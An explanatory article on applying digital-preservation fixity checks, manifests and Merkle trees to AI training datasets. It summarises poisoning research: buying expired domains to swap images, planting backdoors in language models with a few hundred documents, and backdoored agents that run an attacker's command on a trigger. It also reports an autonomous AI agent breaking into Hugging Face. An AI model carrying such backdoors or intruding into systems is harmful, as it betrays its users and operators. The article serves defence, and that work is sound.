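# Using digital preservation fixity checks to secure the provenance of AI training datasets

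## What fixity means and how training datasets are made

Digital preservation keeps digital files usable and trustworthy over long periods, mostly in libraries, archives and museums. One of its basic routines is the fixity check, which shows whether a file has changed since somebody last recorded its state. AI developers have a similar problem on a much larger scale. They train models on billions of web pages and images, which one organisation may collect and another clean, and they often cannot show that the data used in training matches the data originally collected. Since about 2023, security researchers have argued that dataset publishers should adopt at least part of the archivists' routine.

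*We Want You Just the Way You Are* (Library of Congress, 2014) defines fixity as the property of a digital file or object "being fixed or unchanged". A fixity check tests whether a file has changed since a particular moment, so it can't detect anything that happened earlier. Archivists call the data they record at that moment fixity information. It ranges from crude measures, such as the number of files in a folder and the size of each, to precise ones, such as a cryptographic hash.

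### Checking one file

SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit value called a digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. For a file that contains only the five letters "hello", the digest begins 2cf24dba. An archivist stores the digest with the file's other records. A year later, a program reads the file again, computes its digest and compares it with the stored one. If a single flipped bit on the disk has changed "hello" to "Hello" (h and H differ by exactly one bit in the standard text encoding), the new digest begins 185f8db3. The archivist then knows that the file has changed, but not where or why. The University of Melbourne's *Fixity checking* page advises staff to investigate a mismatch, restore an earlier version if necessary, and document the outcome.

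A file-size check would have missed this, since both versions are five bytes long. The National Digital Stewardship Alliance (NDSA), a consortium of preserving institutions, teaches the routine with a photograph and a mirrored copy of it. The original's digest begins 571D78D3 and the copy's begins C4A35727. In its 2025 survey, NDSA (2026) found that 94% of 89 respondents use fixity information. A quarter had never encountered a fixity error, and the most common errors were accidental ones, namely corrupted bit streams and interrupted network transfers.

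A simple error-detecting checksum is enough to catch accidental changes. The Society of American Archivists defines a checksum by that purpose, but notes that people often use the word for cryptographic hashes too. Simple checksums and cryptographic hashes differ greatly when someone is trying to evade the check.

CRC-32, a common checksum, treats the whole file as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor using arithmetic without carries, and keeps the 32-bit remainder. There are about 4.3 billion possible remainders, so the check misses random damage roughly once in 4.3 billion cases. But because the arithmetic is linear, flipping a given set of bits always changes the remainder by the same amount, whatever else is in the file. An attacker can therefore rewrite a document freely, and an ordinary computer can instantly calculate how much the remainder has changed and set four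 spare bytes to change it back.

SHA-256 mixes its input so thoroughly that nobody has found a comparable shortcut. Finding a second file with a given digest would take on the order of 2^256 guesses. Finding any two files that share a digest would take about 2^128, which a machine making a billion billion guesses a second would still need some ten trillion years to complete. MD5, an older hash that produced the values in NDSA's photograph example, no longer offers this protection, because cryptographers have been able to construct pairs of files with the same MD5 value since 2004. This weakness hardly matters for detecting decay on a disk, but it matters for web data, where a stranger may supply the original file and could prepare a harmless version to be recorded and a harmful one with the same MD5 value to swap in later.

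Even SHA-256 uses no secret key, so anyone can compute a digest. An attacker who can replace both the file and its stored digest can therefore make the altered file pass the check.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A matching digest is strong evidence that a file is unchanged. It does not by itself establish that the file comes from its stated source (authenticity), that its history is known (provenance), or that its content is true or safe, though people readily assume it does. A file can lack any one of these four properties and still have the other three.

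- A disk error swaps one letter in an archived weather report. The report did come from the weather service, the archive has complete records of its origin and handling, and the misspelling misleads nobody. Only fixity has failed.
- A dataset lists an accurate article under a newspaper's name, although it came from a hobbyist's website. Nobody has altered the text, and the crawl log gives the true address. The article is still not what its label claims, so it lacks authenticity.
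- Someone finds a government report on an unmarked drive. Its digest matches the one the agency publishes, so the report is genuine and unchanged, and its figures are right. No record shows who copied it or when. What is missing is provenance.
- An archive holds a genuine propaganda leaflet with a full custody record and decades of matching digests. The claims in the leaflet are false.

Archivists openly acknowledge cases like the leaflet. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026), written for a practitioner group led by the Library of Congress, points out that a source can be authentic and still be wrong. It leaves the question of truth to researchers and subject experts. This division of labour works in a reading room, where a historian will eventually question the leaflet, but it works much less well for a training corpus,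 because nobody reads most of the documents.

Fixity information can verify a file's authenticity only if whoever recorded the first digest had the authentic file. Digital Preservation Management's *Other Terminology*, a glossary from a training programme, gives verifying authenticity as the purpose of fixity information but needs this qualification. An archive that receives records directly from the office that made them can often assume they are authentic, while a crawler visiting a website for the first time has much less basis for that assumption.

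### From web crawl to training file

Most large text corpora begin with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves what each server returns. The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. It cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023, which found that the developers of at least 64% of them had used filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

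Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages in 100,000 files, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026). The files are in WARC, a standard format for web archives that keeps the server's full response. They total 84.78 TiB compressed, so an average file is a little under 1 GiB and holds about 21,000 pages. A parallel set of files with only the plain text takes 5.84 TiB, about 7% as much. Common Crawl describes its WARC files as "immutable once written", and at this stage the data looks much like an archive's holdings.

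The resemblance weakens once the cleaning starts, which somebody else usually does. NVIDIA's *Common Crawl* page, part of the manual for its data-curation software, describes how the software downloads the WARC files, decodes the HTML, detects the language, extracts the relevant text with one of several algorithms and writes it in JSONL, a format with one record per line. If two extractors treat even a single menu item or line break differently, they will produce texts with unrelated digests from the same captured page.

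Developers then filter the text, using rules of thumb or a trained classifier, and remove duplicates. Google built C4 in 2019 from one Common Crawl snapshot, and the Pile is an 800-gigabyte collection from 22 sources. Both went through basic filtering for English and for quality, as Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. For their own experiments, they further deduplicated both with an approximate method, which also catches documents that overlap heavily without being identical. Deduplication means that a page may stay in or drop out because of what else is in the corpus, even if the page itself hasn't changed.

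The last step is tokenisation, in which a program cuts the text into short pieces and replaces each piece with a number. It then packs the numbers into large files called shards, often after shuffling the documents. The training program reads only the shards, which contain no file from the crawl in its original form. A matching digest on a WARC file is therefore evidence about a shard only if someone has recorded the steps in between.

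Publishers of image datasets often release a list of web addresses with captions and leave the downloading to the user, because storing and republishing billions of pictures is expensive and raises privacy and copyright problems. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls such a list a distributed dataset. It is a set of N pairs (url_i, c_i), where c_i is the caption or label for address i. The collector looked at address i at time t_i. The user fetches it at some later time t_i′ and receives whatever the server delivers then, so whoever controls the address can change the picture while the caption in the list stays the same. LAION-5B is a well-known example, with five billion pairs that point to several hundred terabytes of images.

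A snapshot is a stored copy of the content as it stood at one time, which the curator publishes as a whole. Common Crawl's releases and the regular dumps of Wikipedia are snapshots. Users of a snapshot can in principle all check their copies against the same digests. Users of a distributed dataset can do this only if the publisher hashed each picture at the time of collection and included the hashes in its list of links.

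### Poisoning and four kinds of change

Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. Some poisoning targets a single input, for example to make an image classifier mislabel one photograph. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a classifier might misread road signs only when they carry a certain yellow sticker. Testers who do not know about the sticker are unlikely to try it, so the classifier may pass every test.

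Carlini and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which poisoning just 0.001% of a dataset was enough for some attacks. In a collection of 400 million images, that is 4,000 pictures. A few thousand well-chosen replacements might therefore affect a large model, while one flipped bit among two billion pages almost certainly would not, because large models tolerate a lot of random noise. Archives usually have different priorities, since an archivist treats each damaged file as a loss in its own right.

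Four kinds of change can make a training file differ from what somebody recorded or expected:

- Storage corruption: a fault in a disk, a memory chip or a network connection alters a file or cuts it short. Nobody intends it. The errors that NDSA's respondents reported most often belong here.
- Source drift: a web address or a hosted dataset begins to deliver something different, without notice to those who use it. Most drift is probably innocent, as when a site re-encodes its pictures or gives every page a new footer.
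- Announced revision: a maintainer changes the data, or the way of collecting it, and says so. Common Crawl used to cut off captured content at 1 MiB. From the crawl of March 2025 the limit is 5 MiB, and a notice on its website records this. A long page that never changed can therefore have different bytes in crawls from before and after that date.
- Tampering: someone alters data on purpose to deceive or harm its users. This can happen in storage, in transit, or at the source, for example when a stranger buys a lapsed domain and replaces the pictures on it.

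Mechanically, the lapsed domain is also a case of source drift. It is tampering because of the buyer's purpose, which an investigator can't determine from the bytes. A fixity check returns only a match or a mismatch, and a mismatch looks the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs other evidence, such as an undamaged second copy, a published list of revisions, or the ownership record of a domain. If the tampering happened before the first digest was computed, the check will not produce a mismatch.

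When machine-learning researchers speak of drift or shift in data, they usually mean statistical distribution shift, a growing difference between the data a model learned from and the data it processes in use. This can happen without any change to a file. Longpre and colleagues found that a gap in time between pretraining data and evaluation data lowers a model's performance, and that fine-tuning does not make up for it. Perfect fixity does not reduce this problem for a corpus from 2019, because its text has stayed the same while the world has changed.

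### Who has proposed the transfer, and how far it has gone

Security researchers came to the idea through work on attacks and defences. Carlini and colleagues asked publishers to add SHA-256 hashes to their address lists, and suggested public logs that would show whether every user receives the same dataset. A later security proposal, *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026), recommends that developers commit the hashes of their training datasets to an append-only log before training begins. Archival scholars have also studied AI data, including Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*. Murray and Sternfeld want to adapt established preservation practice to AI, but they write about the holdings of libraries, archives and museums. The security proposals cover hashes and logs but contain little about scheduled checks or independent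 copies.

No public web-scale corpus appears to combine all of these practices. The maintainers of six image-text datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. Three large datasets released after their paper first appeared (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had none.

Common Crawl has made partial progress towards fixity. In December 2024 Constellation Network (2024), a blockchain company, announced a ledger for validating the crawl data. The following April Common Crawl (2025) wrote that it expected to have its checksums on that ledger "later this year". No post on the Common Crawl blog between July 2025 and early November 2026 announces that this has happened, although the blog does describe an experimental second copy of parts of the archive on the hosting site Hugging Face. The file lists that accompany the August 2026 crawl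 include no manifest of file digests. A manifest of 100,000 SHA-256 digests, at 32 bytes each, would take up only 3.2 megabytes. Common Crawl also released the first stable version of its official download tool in August 2026. *Announcing the First Stable Release of CC-Downloader* (2026) describes how the tool retries failed requests without overloading the servers, but does not mention checking digests.

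Smaller projects show that at least the recording is feasible. *AcroMELD* (2026), a system for recovering fillable PDF forms, ties each training run to a sealed data index and to digests of its code and results, so that nobody can swap the data behind a reported model without detection. The paper adds that this does not make an experiment correct. According to *SciCheck* (2026), most general software for machine-learning integrity validates data, but none of it produces a record that an outsider could audit. It is not publicly known whether the large AI companies keep such records for their private corpora.

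## How a dataset can change between collection and use

Months or years often pass between collecting a dataset and training on it. In that time people store the data, copy it to new hosts and download it again, and each step can alter it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that checks datasets and models as they load into a graphics processor. The paper assumes that an attacker might tamper with the data in transit, on the user's own storage, or at the site that hosts it. Faulty hardware can also damage data in any of these places.

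### Disks and transfers

Most disks never corrupt data silently, but a few do so repeatedly. In *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues examined logs from 1.53 million drives in commercial storage systems over 41 months from January 2004. These systems store a checksum with every 4-kilobyte block and check the block against it on every read. They also read through whole disks in the background, about once every two weeks on average, which finds damage even in files that nobody opens. The logs contained about 400,000 mismatches, all from 3,855 disks. At least one mismatch occurred on 0.86% of the cheaper "nearline" drives and 0.065% of enterprise drives. Half of the affected disks had three mismatches or fewer, while the worst had 33,000.

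Stray bits cause only some of this damage. A drive may write only part of a block, or write the block in the wrong place. It may also report a write as complete without making it, which leaves the old block on the disk with its old checksum, and the two still match. The storage systems could catch some of these cases because each block also carried a label identifying its file. A digest of the whole file, stored elsewhere, would also expose the stale block.

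CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found more errors when it tested its own machines. According to StorageMojo (2007), a data storage blog, CERN staff wrote a 2-gigabyte test file to more than 3,000 machines every two hours for five weeks and read it back each time. They found 500 errors on 100 machines. That schedule works out to about 2.5 petabytes written, or roughly one error per 5 terabytes. This result is hard to compare with that of Bairavasundaram and colleagues, because CERN counted machines and wrote to them constantly, while they counted single disks in ordinary service. The hardware in both cases is also about twenty years old.

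CERN's rate still allows a rough estimate. Common Crawl's August 2026 files total 93 terabytes (84.78 TiB), so a single copy would pick up around 18 errors. These would have no noticeable effect on a model, but they could make up to 18 of the 100,000 files fail a digest check, and somebody would then have to rule out tampering by an intruder.

A dataset can also change during transfer. An interrupted download leaves an incomplete file, which even a size check catches. If the connection is unencrypted, an attacker between the host and the user can alter the data without changing its size.

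### Hosted datasets that change under the same name

A host can also deliberately replace a file without changing its name or address. In *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, Freilich and Kesselheim (2025) examined 232 datasets that the US health department, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Veterans Affairs had modified between 20 January and 25 March 2025. They compared each dataset by hand with an older copy in the Internet Archive. The wording of 114 had changed substantially, and in 106 of those "gender" had been replaced with "sex". Only 15 of the 114 gave any indication of the change.

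One of the datasets describes veterans' use of health care in 2021. It went unmodified from its publication in 2022 until 5 March 2025, when a column called "gender" became "sex". Its official change log was still empty on 1 May. The agencies have not explained the changes, though Freilich and Kesselheim suspect that the agencies were following a presidential order on gender. The new label can make the data wrong, since some people answer a question about sex differently from one about gender (Euronews, 2025). A model trained on the renamed column would learn from answers about gender that are labelled as answers about sex.

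The 49% share of altered datasets is weak evidence about government data in general, because the sample contained only datasets modified in those nine weeks. The comparison also covered only words, so it is unclear whether any numbers changed. Digests recorded before January would have made it possible to detect altered numbers as well as altered headings. Freilich and Kesselheim had to rely on whatever copies the Internet Archive held, and they excluded datasets for which it had none.

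Machine-learning researchers have had similar trouble in much less political circumstances. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes a dataset that people had used for years before anyone discovered that several widely publicised versions differed in some of their measurements. The paper suggests that repositories assign a new version number whenever a data file changes. This would prevent accidental confusion, but users would still depend on the repository to apply the rule.

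Sometimes the data disappears. By July 2026, the dataset-sharing site Kaggle had removed a collection of stroke images after a journal complained about copyright. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* also covers a paper on a stroke-prediction model trained on Kaggle images. A journal retracted the paper that June, partly because its dataset "can no longer be verified through its original source". Someone who still had a copy of the dataset and a published digest could at least show that the copy was the one the researchers had used.

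A name can also pass to a new owner. The hosting site Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher's account name and the model's own name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after an owner deleted an account, anyone could register the account name again and publish something else under the full old name. They did this with models that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still offered to customers, and the services deployed the replacements. Google has since begun scanning daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist. Saraf and Balassiano did not test datasets, but any program that fetches a dataset only by name also assumes that the name still belongs to the same people.

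### Intruders and insiders

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the machines that process uploads. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent carried out the whole operation. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face found "no evidence of tampering" with public models or datasets.

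The company was probably in the best position to know. But to confirm the finding for a particular dataset, outsiders would need a digest from before that weekend, stored where the intruder could not reach it. They could then download the dataset, hash it and compare the two digests.

Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who sabotaged its internal models. An employee could do the same to a dataset without having to break in. If that employee can also edit the list of digests, checking the dataset against it will not help.

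### Web addresses with new owners

An attacker can take control of part of a distributed dataset by buying expired domain names that host its images. When a domain's holder stops paying the regular fee, anyone can register the name. The new owner then decides what downloaders receive, and doesn't need to know when they will come. People who downloaded the dataset earlier have the original images, so two groups of researchers can work from identical lists and train on different data. Carlini and colleagues named this split-view poisoning.

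They measured the opportunity in ten image datasets released between 2010 and 2022. A domain counted as expired if four lookups, made from two data centres in May and August 2022, all showed that it no longer existed. It counted as buyable if a registrar was also offering it for sale. They then ranked the buyable domains by pictures per dollar. The table shows six of the ten datasets, with the last column calculated from the paper's percentages.

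| Dataset | Released | Pictures | Share on expired domains | Pictures controllable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 14,000 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 4,400 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 190 |

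Older datasets have lost the largest share of their domains, but recent ones are so big that buying their expired domains gives control of far more images for the same money. At July 2023 prices, a buyer could control at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets for less than $60 a year, which is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because its makers took almost a year to collect it, and some of the domains expired during that time.

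Two of the ten datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already included cryptographic hashes of their pictures. Almost none of the programs people used to download the pictures checked these hashes.

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone still downloaded these datasets from the original addresses. They bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged about 15 million requests a month. Most visitors to an old domain are search engines and other crawlers, so the researchers counted a visitor as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on the purchased domains, including some from all six. At least half of its requests also had to be for listed pictures. For CC-3M, these conditions reduced 2,401 visitors to 64. Over six months, the researchers still counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They returned an error message to every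 request, so nobody received a harmful picture.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different pictures. In CC-3M, where they had the original images, they found one such domain with more than ten pictures. Its new owner was a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image request. They found none in LAION-400M, although by their measure 175 million of its pictures had changed between November 2021 and April 2022. This is only moderately reassuring, because they examined a few thousand of the more than four million domains with changed pictures, and an attacker with a handful of small domains could have gone undetected.

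The researchers tested what a domain buyer could do to a model by training one on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures in their own copy, or 0.00025% of the data. The model was of the CLIP type, which learns to match pictures with captions. A domain buyer can't rewrite captions, so the researchers picked addresses whose existing captions already suited their purpose and whose domains would have cost at most $1,000 in total. They tried to make the model misclassify a chosen picture as a particular kind of object, which worked in 60% of cases, and to make a common safety filter classify a chosen picture as sexual or otherwise unsafe, which worked in more than 90%. They trained only one model for this test, but the budget it assumes is generous, since the 41,000 pictures available for $60 are about forty times as many as the attack needed.

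### How few altered documents are enough

Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training text. Larger corpora would then be safer, because the attacker would have to plant more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training text for each of these eight setups, and ran every combination three times.

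The poisoned documents were meant to plant a simple backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appears. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, or how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200.

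The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text but was no harder to poison. In tests on fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

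Models learn to produce gibberish easily, but an attacker would rarely gain much from it. Souly and colleagues also found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Their largest model is small by current standards, so the figure of 250 may not hold for the biggest systems. Still, their results show that the size of a corpus is poor protection against poisoning.

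A more dangerous backdoor seems to require many more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands, and tried to make them run an attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared. They used the open Qwen3 design to train models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then put each model through the usual later stages of training, using only clean data.

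The backdoor survived, and the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command for 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was ordinary text that can turn up in a user's normal work. The two smaller models did so for 51.9% and 13.1%. A request counted as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the 4-billion-parameter agent's rate was only 10.5%.

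Ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after their initial training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never ran the command.

A rate of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents in this corpus, two thousand times as many as in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, or 0.0005%, with the rare trigger, and the agent still ran the command for 1.4% of requests. That result comes from a single training run, and in a run with more poison, 0.01%, the agent ran the command less often, for 0.8% of requests, so the exact value means little. The number of documents an attacker needs evidently depends on the intended misbehaviour and how reliably it must occur. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the provenance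 of pretraining data as part of an agent's security.

### What a detector has to notice

A check for tampering needs to catch even the smallest attacks that work. Suppose an intruder alters 250 pages in a stored copy of the August 2026 crawl, or one page in 8.6 million. The page count, average length and mix of languages would look the same. Reading the pages might not help either, because the most effective poison in the agent experiments looked like ordinary technical writing. A digest comparison flags an altered page however innocent the new text looks.

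A spot check would have to be large to be likely to find an altered page. If someone compares the digests of a randomly chosen fraction s of the pages, the chance of missing all 250 altered ones is (1 − s)^250. A check of one million pages therefore has an 11% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, s must be about 1.2%, or some 25 million pages. A computer can easily check that many, and with more time it can check the whole collection. Comparing digests can't detect a page that was already poisoned when the crawler fetched it, or a Wikipedia edit timed to land in a snapshot.

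A few mismatches in a stored snapshot that nobody is supposed to modify are a clear signal, and the investigator only has to rule out bad disks and careless copying. A distributed dataset is much harder to check, because websites constantly change their pictures for harmless reasons. If an attacker had replaced 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M by April 2022, those would have been about one in 175,000 of the changed pictures, because 175 million had changed anyway. A detector for such a dataset has to distinguish a few hundred or a few thousand malicious changes, among billions of items, from a far larger number of innocent ones.

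## Checksums, manifests and scheduled checks

Comparing digests can expose 250 altered pages among two billion, but only if someone recorded the digests before the alteration and later checks the pages against them. *Checking Your Digital Content* (De Stefano, Fleischhauer and colleagues, 2014) describes the routine archives use to do both. They record a digest when a file arrives, check the file after every move and at regular intervals, log the results, and replace damaged files from a good copy.

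### From receipt to repair

If the sender has supplied a digest, the archive computes its own on arrival and compares the two. Otherwise it computes a first digest as soon as it can. A sender's digest is better because it can also reveal changes during transfer, but according to NDSA's *Results of the 2021 Fixity Survey and Fixity Case Studies* (2021), getting one "remains a challenge". A web crawler almost never gets one, because ordinary websites don't publish digests of their pages.

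The digests go into a manifest. Many libraries package their files in a standard format called BagIt. Kunze, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)*, define a bag as a folder with the files themselves in a subfolder called "data", a two-line declaration of the format version and text encoding, and at least one manifest. Each line of the manifest gives a digest and the path of the file it belongs to. Suppose a bag holds two text files, one containing "hello" and the other "Hello". With the digests shortened, its manifest-sha256.txt is:

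```
2cf24dba…938b9824  data/page1.txt
185f8db3…26381969  data/page2.txt
```

A bag is complete if every file in the manifest is present and the manifest lists every file in the data folder. It is valid if it is complete and all the digests match. The completeness rule helps detect poisoning. An intruder who adds 250 new documents to a folder doesn't change the digest of any existing file, so a program that checked only the files listed in the manifest would miss them. A bag can also state its total size and number of files, so the receiver can spot an interrupted delivery before checking the digests.

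BagIt has a version of the distributed dataset, in which the sender can leave files out of the bag and list the web addresses from which the receiver downloads them. The manifest must still contain a digest for every file on that list, so if a domain's new owner serves a different picture, the bag fails validation. This is essentially what Carlini and colleagues later asked dataset publishers to do. However, the standard's example is a single 217-megabyte photograph on a Library of Congress server, and one missing or changed file makes the whole bag invalid. A bag with 400 million pictures on strangers' websites would probably become invalid within days, for innocent reasons.

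The manifest is stored inside the bag, so an attacker who can alter the files can usually rewrite the manifest to match. Kunze and colleagues write that the format "is not designed to be secure against active attacks" and recommend additional measures such as digital signatures.

The archive checks the digests again after each transfer. Networks have their own error checks, but these are so short that different data can produce the same value. For example, "plumless" and "buckeroo" have the same CRC-32 value, 4ddb0c25 (Newman and Rife, 2017). Comparing digests also catches mistakes that network checks can't, such as a script copying the wrong version of a file.

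After that, the archive checks the files at intervals. The University of Melbourne cites a rule of thumb from the Digital Preservation Coalition to check tapes once a year and hard drives every six months. APTrust, a preservation service shared by US universities, has promised its depositors a check every 90 days. According to APTrust's *Fixity* page, a program looks every half hour for files that are due and typically queues 2,500 of them. A second program runs each file through SHA-256 and saves the result as an event in PREMIS, a standard format for preservation records. This adds up to more than 40 million checks a year. APTrust does not check the copies it keeps in Amazon's slow, cheap archive storage.

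Archival software of this kind handles each file as a separate job, which would be too slow for individual web pages. At APTrust's settings, the queue can take 120,000 files a day. The 100,000 files of the August 2026 Common Crawl would fit into one day's queue, although reading them would take longer. Their 2.14 billion pages would take 49 years if each were a separate job. A dataset publisher who wants a digest for every page would have to compute the digests in bulk while reading the large files.

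The log is useful mainly when something goes wrong. If a file matched on 1 March and failed on 30 May, it changed between those dates. A developer could rule out the change for every model trained on data from that copy before March, and examine those trained in April and May more closely. De Stefano and colleagues also point out that a cluster of failed checks can reveal a failing disk.

A schedule of checks designed to detect decay can miss deliberate tampering. Damaged bits stay damaged until someone repairs them, so a quarterly check will eventually find them. But an intruder could alter a dataset in April, wait for a training run to read it, and restore the original in May. The checks on 1 March and 30 May would both pass. To detect this kind of tampering, developers have to check data at the moment they use it.

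To repair damaged data, an archive needs another copy whose digest matches the recorded one. The digest shows which copy is right, but it can't recreate lost content. De Stefano and colleagues advise archives to test their repair process before they need it.

### What NDSA recommends and what archives do

NDSA's *Levels of Digital Preservation* (2026) is a grid that archives use to assess themselves, with four levels in each of five areas. These are the requirements for integrity:

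| Level | Requirements for integrity |
|---|---|
| 1. Know your content | Verify digests that came with the content and create them where none did. Check all content for viruses and quarantine it as needed. |
| 2. Protect your content | Verify digests when moving or copying content. Keep a backup of the digests in a separate place. Use write-blockers, which stop a computer from changing the original media it reads. |
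| 3. Monitor your content | Verify digests at fixed intervals. Document the checks and their outcomes. Audit on demand. |
| 4. Sustain your content | Verify digests after specific events. Replace or repair corrupted content. |

The wording dates from 2019, and NDSA (2026) kept it when releasing version 2.1 in March. NDSA also stressed that not every organisation needs to aim for Level 4.

The grid applies fairly well to training data. A publisher who adds a column of hashes to a list of image addresses has done the main part of Level 1. Level 2 depends on the people who download the images, because they make the copies. The virus check is relevant too, because the intruder at Hugging Face got in through a dataset that ran code. Orbis Cascade Alliance's *File Fixity & Data Integrity* explains an older version of the grid step by step. At Level 4, that version also required that no one person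 be able to write to all copies, which would limit what a disgruntled employee could do to a corpus.

Level 2 calls for a backup of the digests because they can be lost or damaged as easily as the files. In *Lots of Checksums Keep Stuff Safer*, Taylor (2019) argues that digests are more vulnerable than the files, since an archive often keeps them all in one central store. Taylor proposes keeping many copies of the digests and only a few of the content. The extra digests take up very little space, but they are no use once the last good copy of the content is lost.

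Institutions vary in when and how they check fixity. In a 2011 survey of 56 NDSA members (Library of Congress, 2012), 88% did some kind of fixity checking, but only 57% checked before and after events such as receiving new content, 43% checked on a fixed schedule, and 32% checked random samples. Ten years later, over 96% of 116 respondents used fixity information, but most still started the checking software by hand. According to *Changing Practices in Fixity* (Krabbenhoeft, Kussmann and colleagues, 2021), the field encourages checking but has no agreed best practice. Nearly all the 2021 respondents came from English-speaking countries, and institutions that answer a fixity survey probably care about fixity more than most. AI developers who wanted to adopt the routine could draw on plenty of experience, but they would find no settled standard for how often to check.

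### Do archives check too much?

Some practitioners think archives rely too heavily on scheduled checks. Jefferies, the head of innovation at Oxford's Bodleian Libraries, points out that storage devices already detect and correct small errors. At worst, a drive fails to read about one bit in 10^14, or 12 terabytes, and reports the failure. At that rate, a full read of the August 2026 Common Crawl would produce about seven errors, all of them reported. Jefferies finds that almost all the failures archives see are transmission errors, in which the wrong data reached the disk. An archive should therefore check immediately after each transfer rather than wait months for the next scheduled check.

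In the NDSA (2021) survey, nearly 27% of respondents had never seen a fixity check fail, and nearly 11% saw failures several times a year, most commonly because of interrupted network transfers.

Another objection is the resources that checks require. Garnett, Winter and Simpson, in *Checksums on Modern Filesystems*, estimate that regular checks of a whole collection can multiply a repository's yearly processor use by ten or more. They would leave much of the checking to file systems such as ZFS, which verify block checksums on every read and repair a bad block from a mirrored copy. Sanchez, in *Rethinking Fixity in the Midst of its Costs*, also counts the staff time required.

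There are two good arguments for separate checks. Bairavasundaram and colleagues found silent corruption in the drive logs they examined, though it was rare. More importantly for tampering, De Stefano and colleagues note that a file system cannot catch changes that people make through it. If someone with the right password overwrites a document, ZFS computes new checksums for the new text and treats it as intact. The change can be detected only by comparing the document with a digest recorded earlier and stored elsewhere.

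For training data, Jefferies seems right about when to run checks. A corpus moves between organisations and machines far more often than a typical archival collection, and checking it at each move will catch most accidents. Jefferies also warns that an attacker would find it easier to attack the curators' workflow than several well-guarded storage sites, because the workflow can make a change look legitimate. In AI development, the equivalent workflow is the series of scripts that extract and filter text before anyone writes a manifest of the result.

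### One hash for a whole corpus

A manifest with a SHA-256 digest for each of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 crawl would take 68 gigabytes. That is only 0.07% of the crawl's size, but it is inconvenient for someone who wants to check a single page. With a Merkle tree, the publisher needs to publish only one hash. The diagram shows a tree over eight documents. The publisher hashes each document to get h1 to h8, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash, called the root, is left.

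```
                      root*
            ┌───────────┴───────────┐
          h1-4                    h5-8*
       ┌────┴────┐             ┌────┴────┐
     h1-2      h3-4          h5-6*     h7-8
     ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐         ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐
    h1   h2   h3   h4       h5   h6*  h7   h8
```

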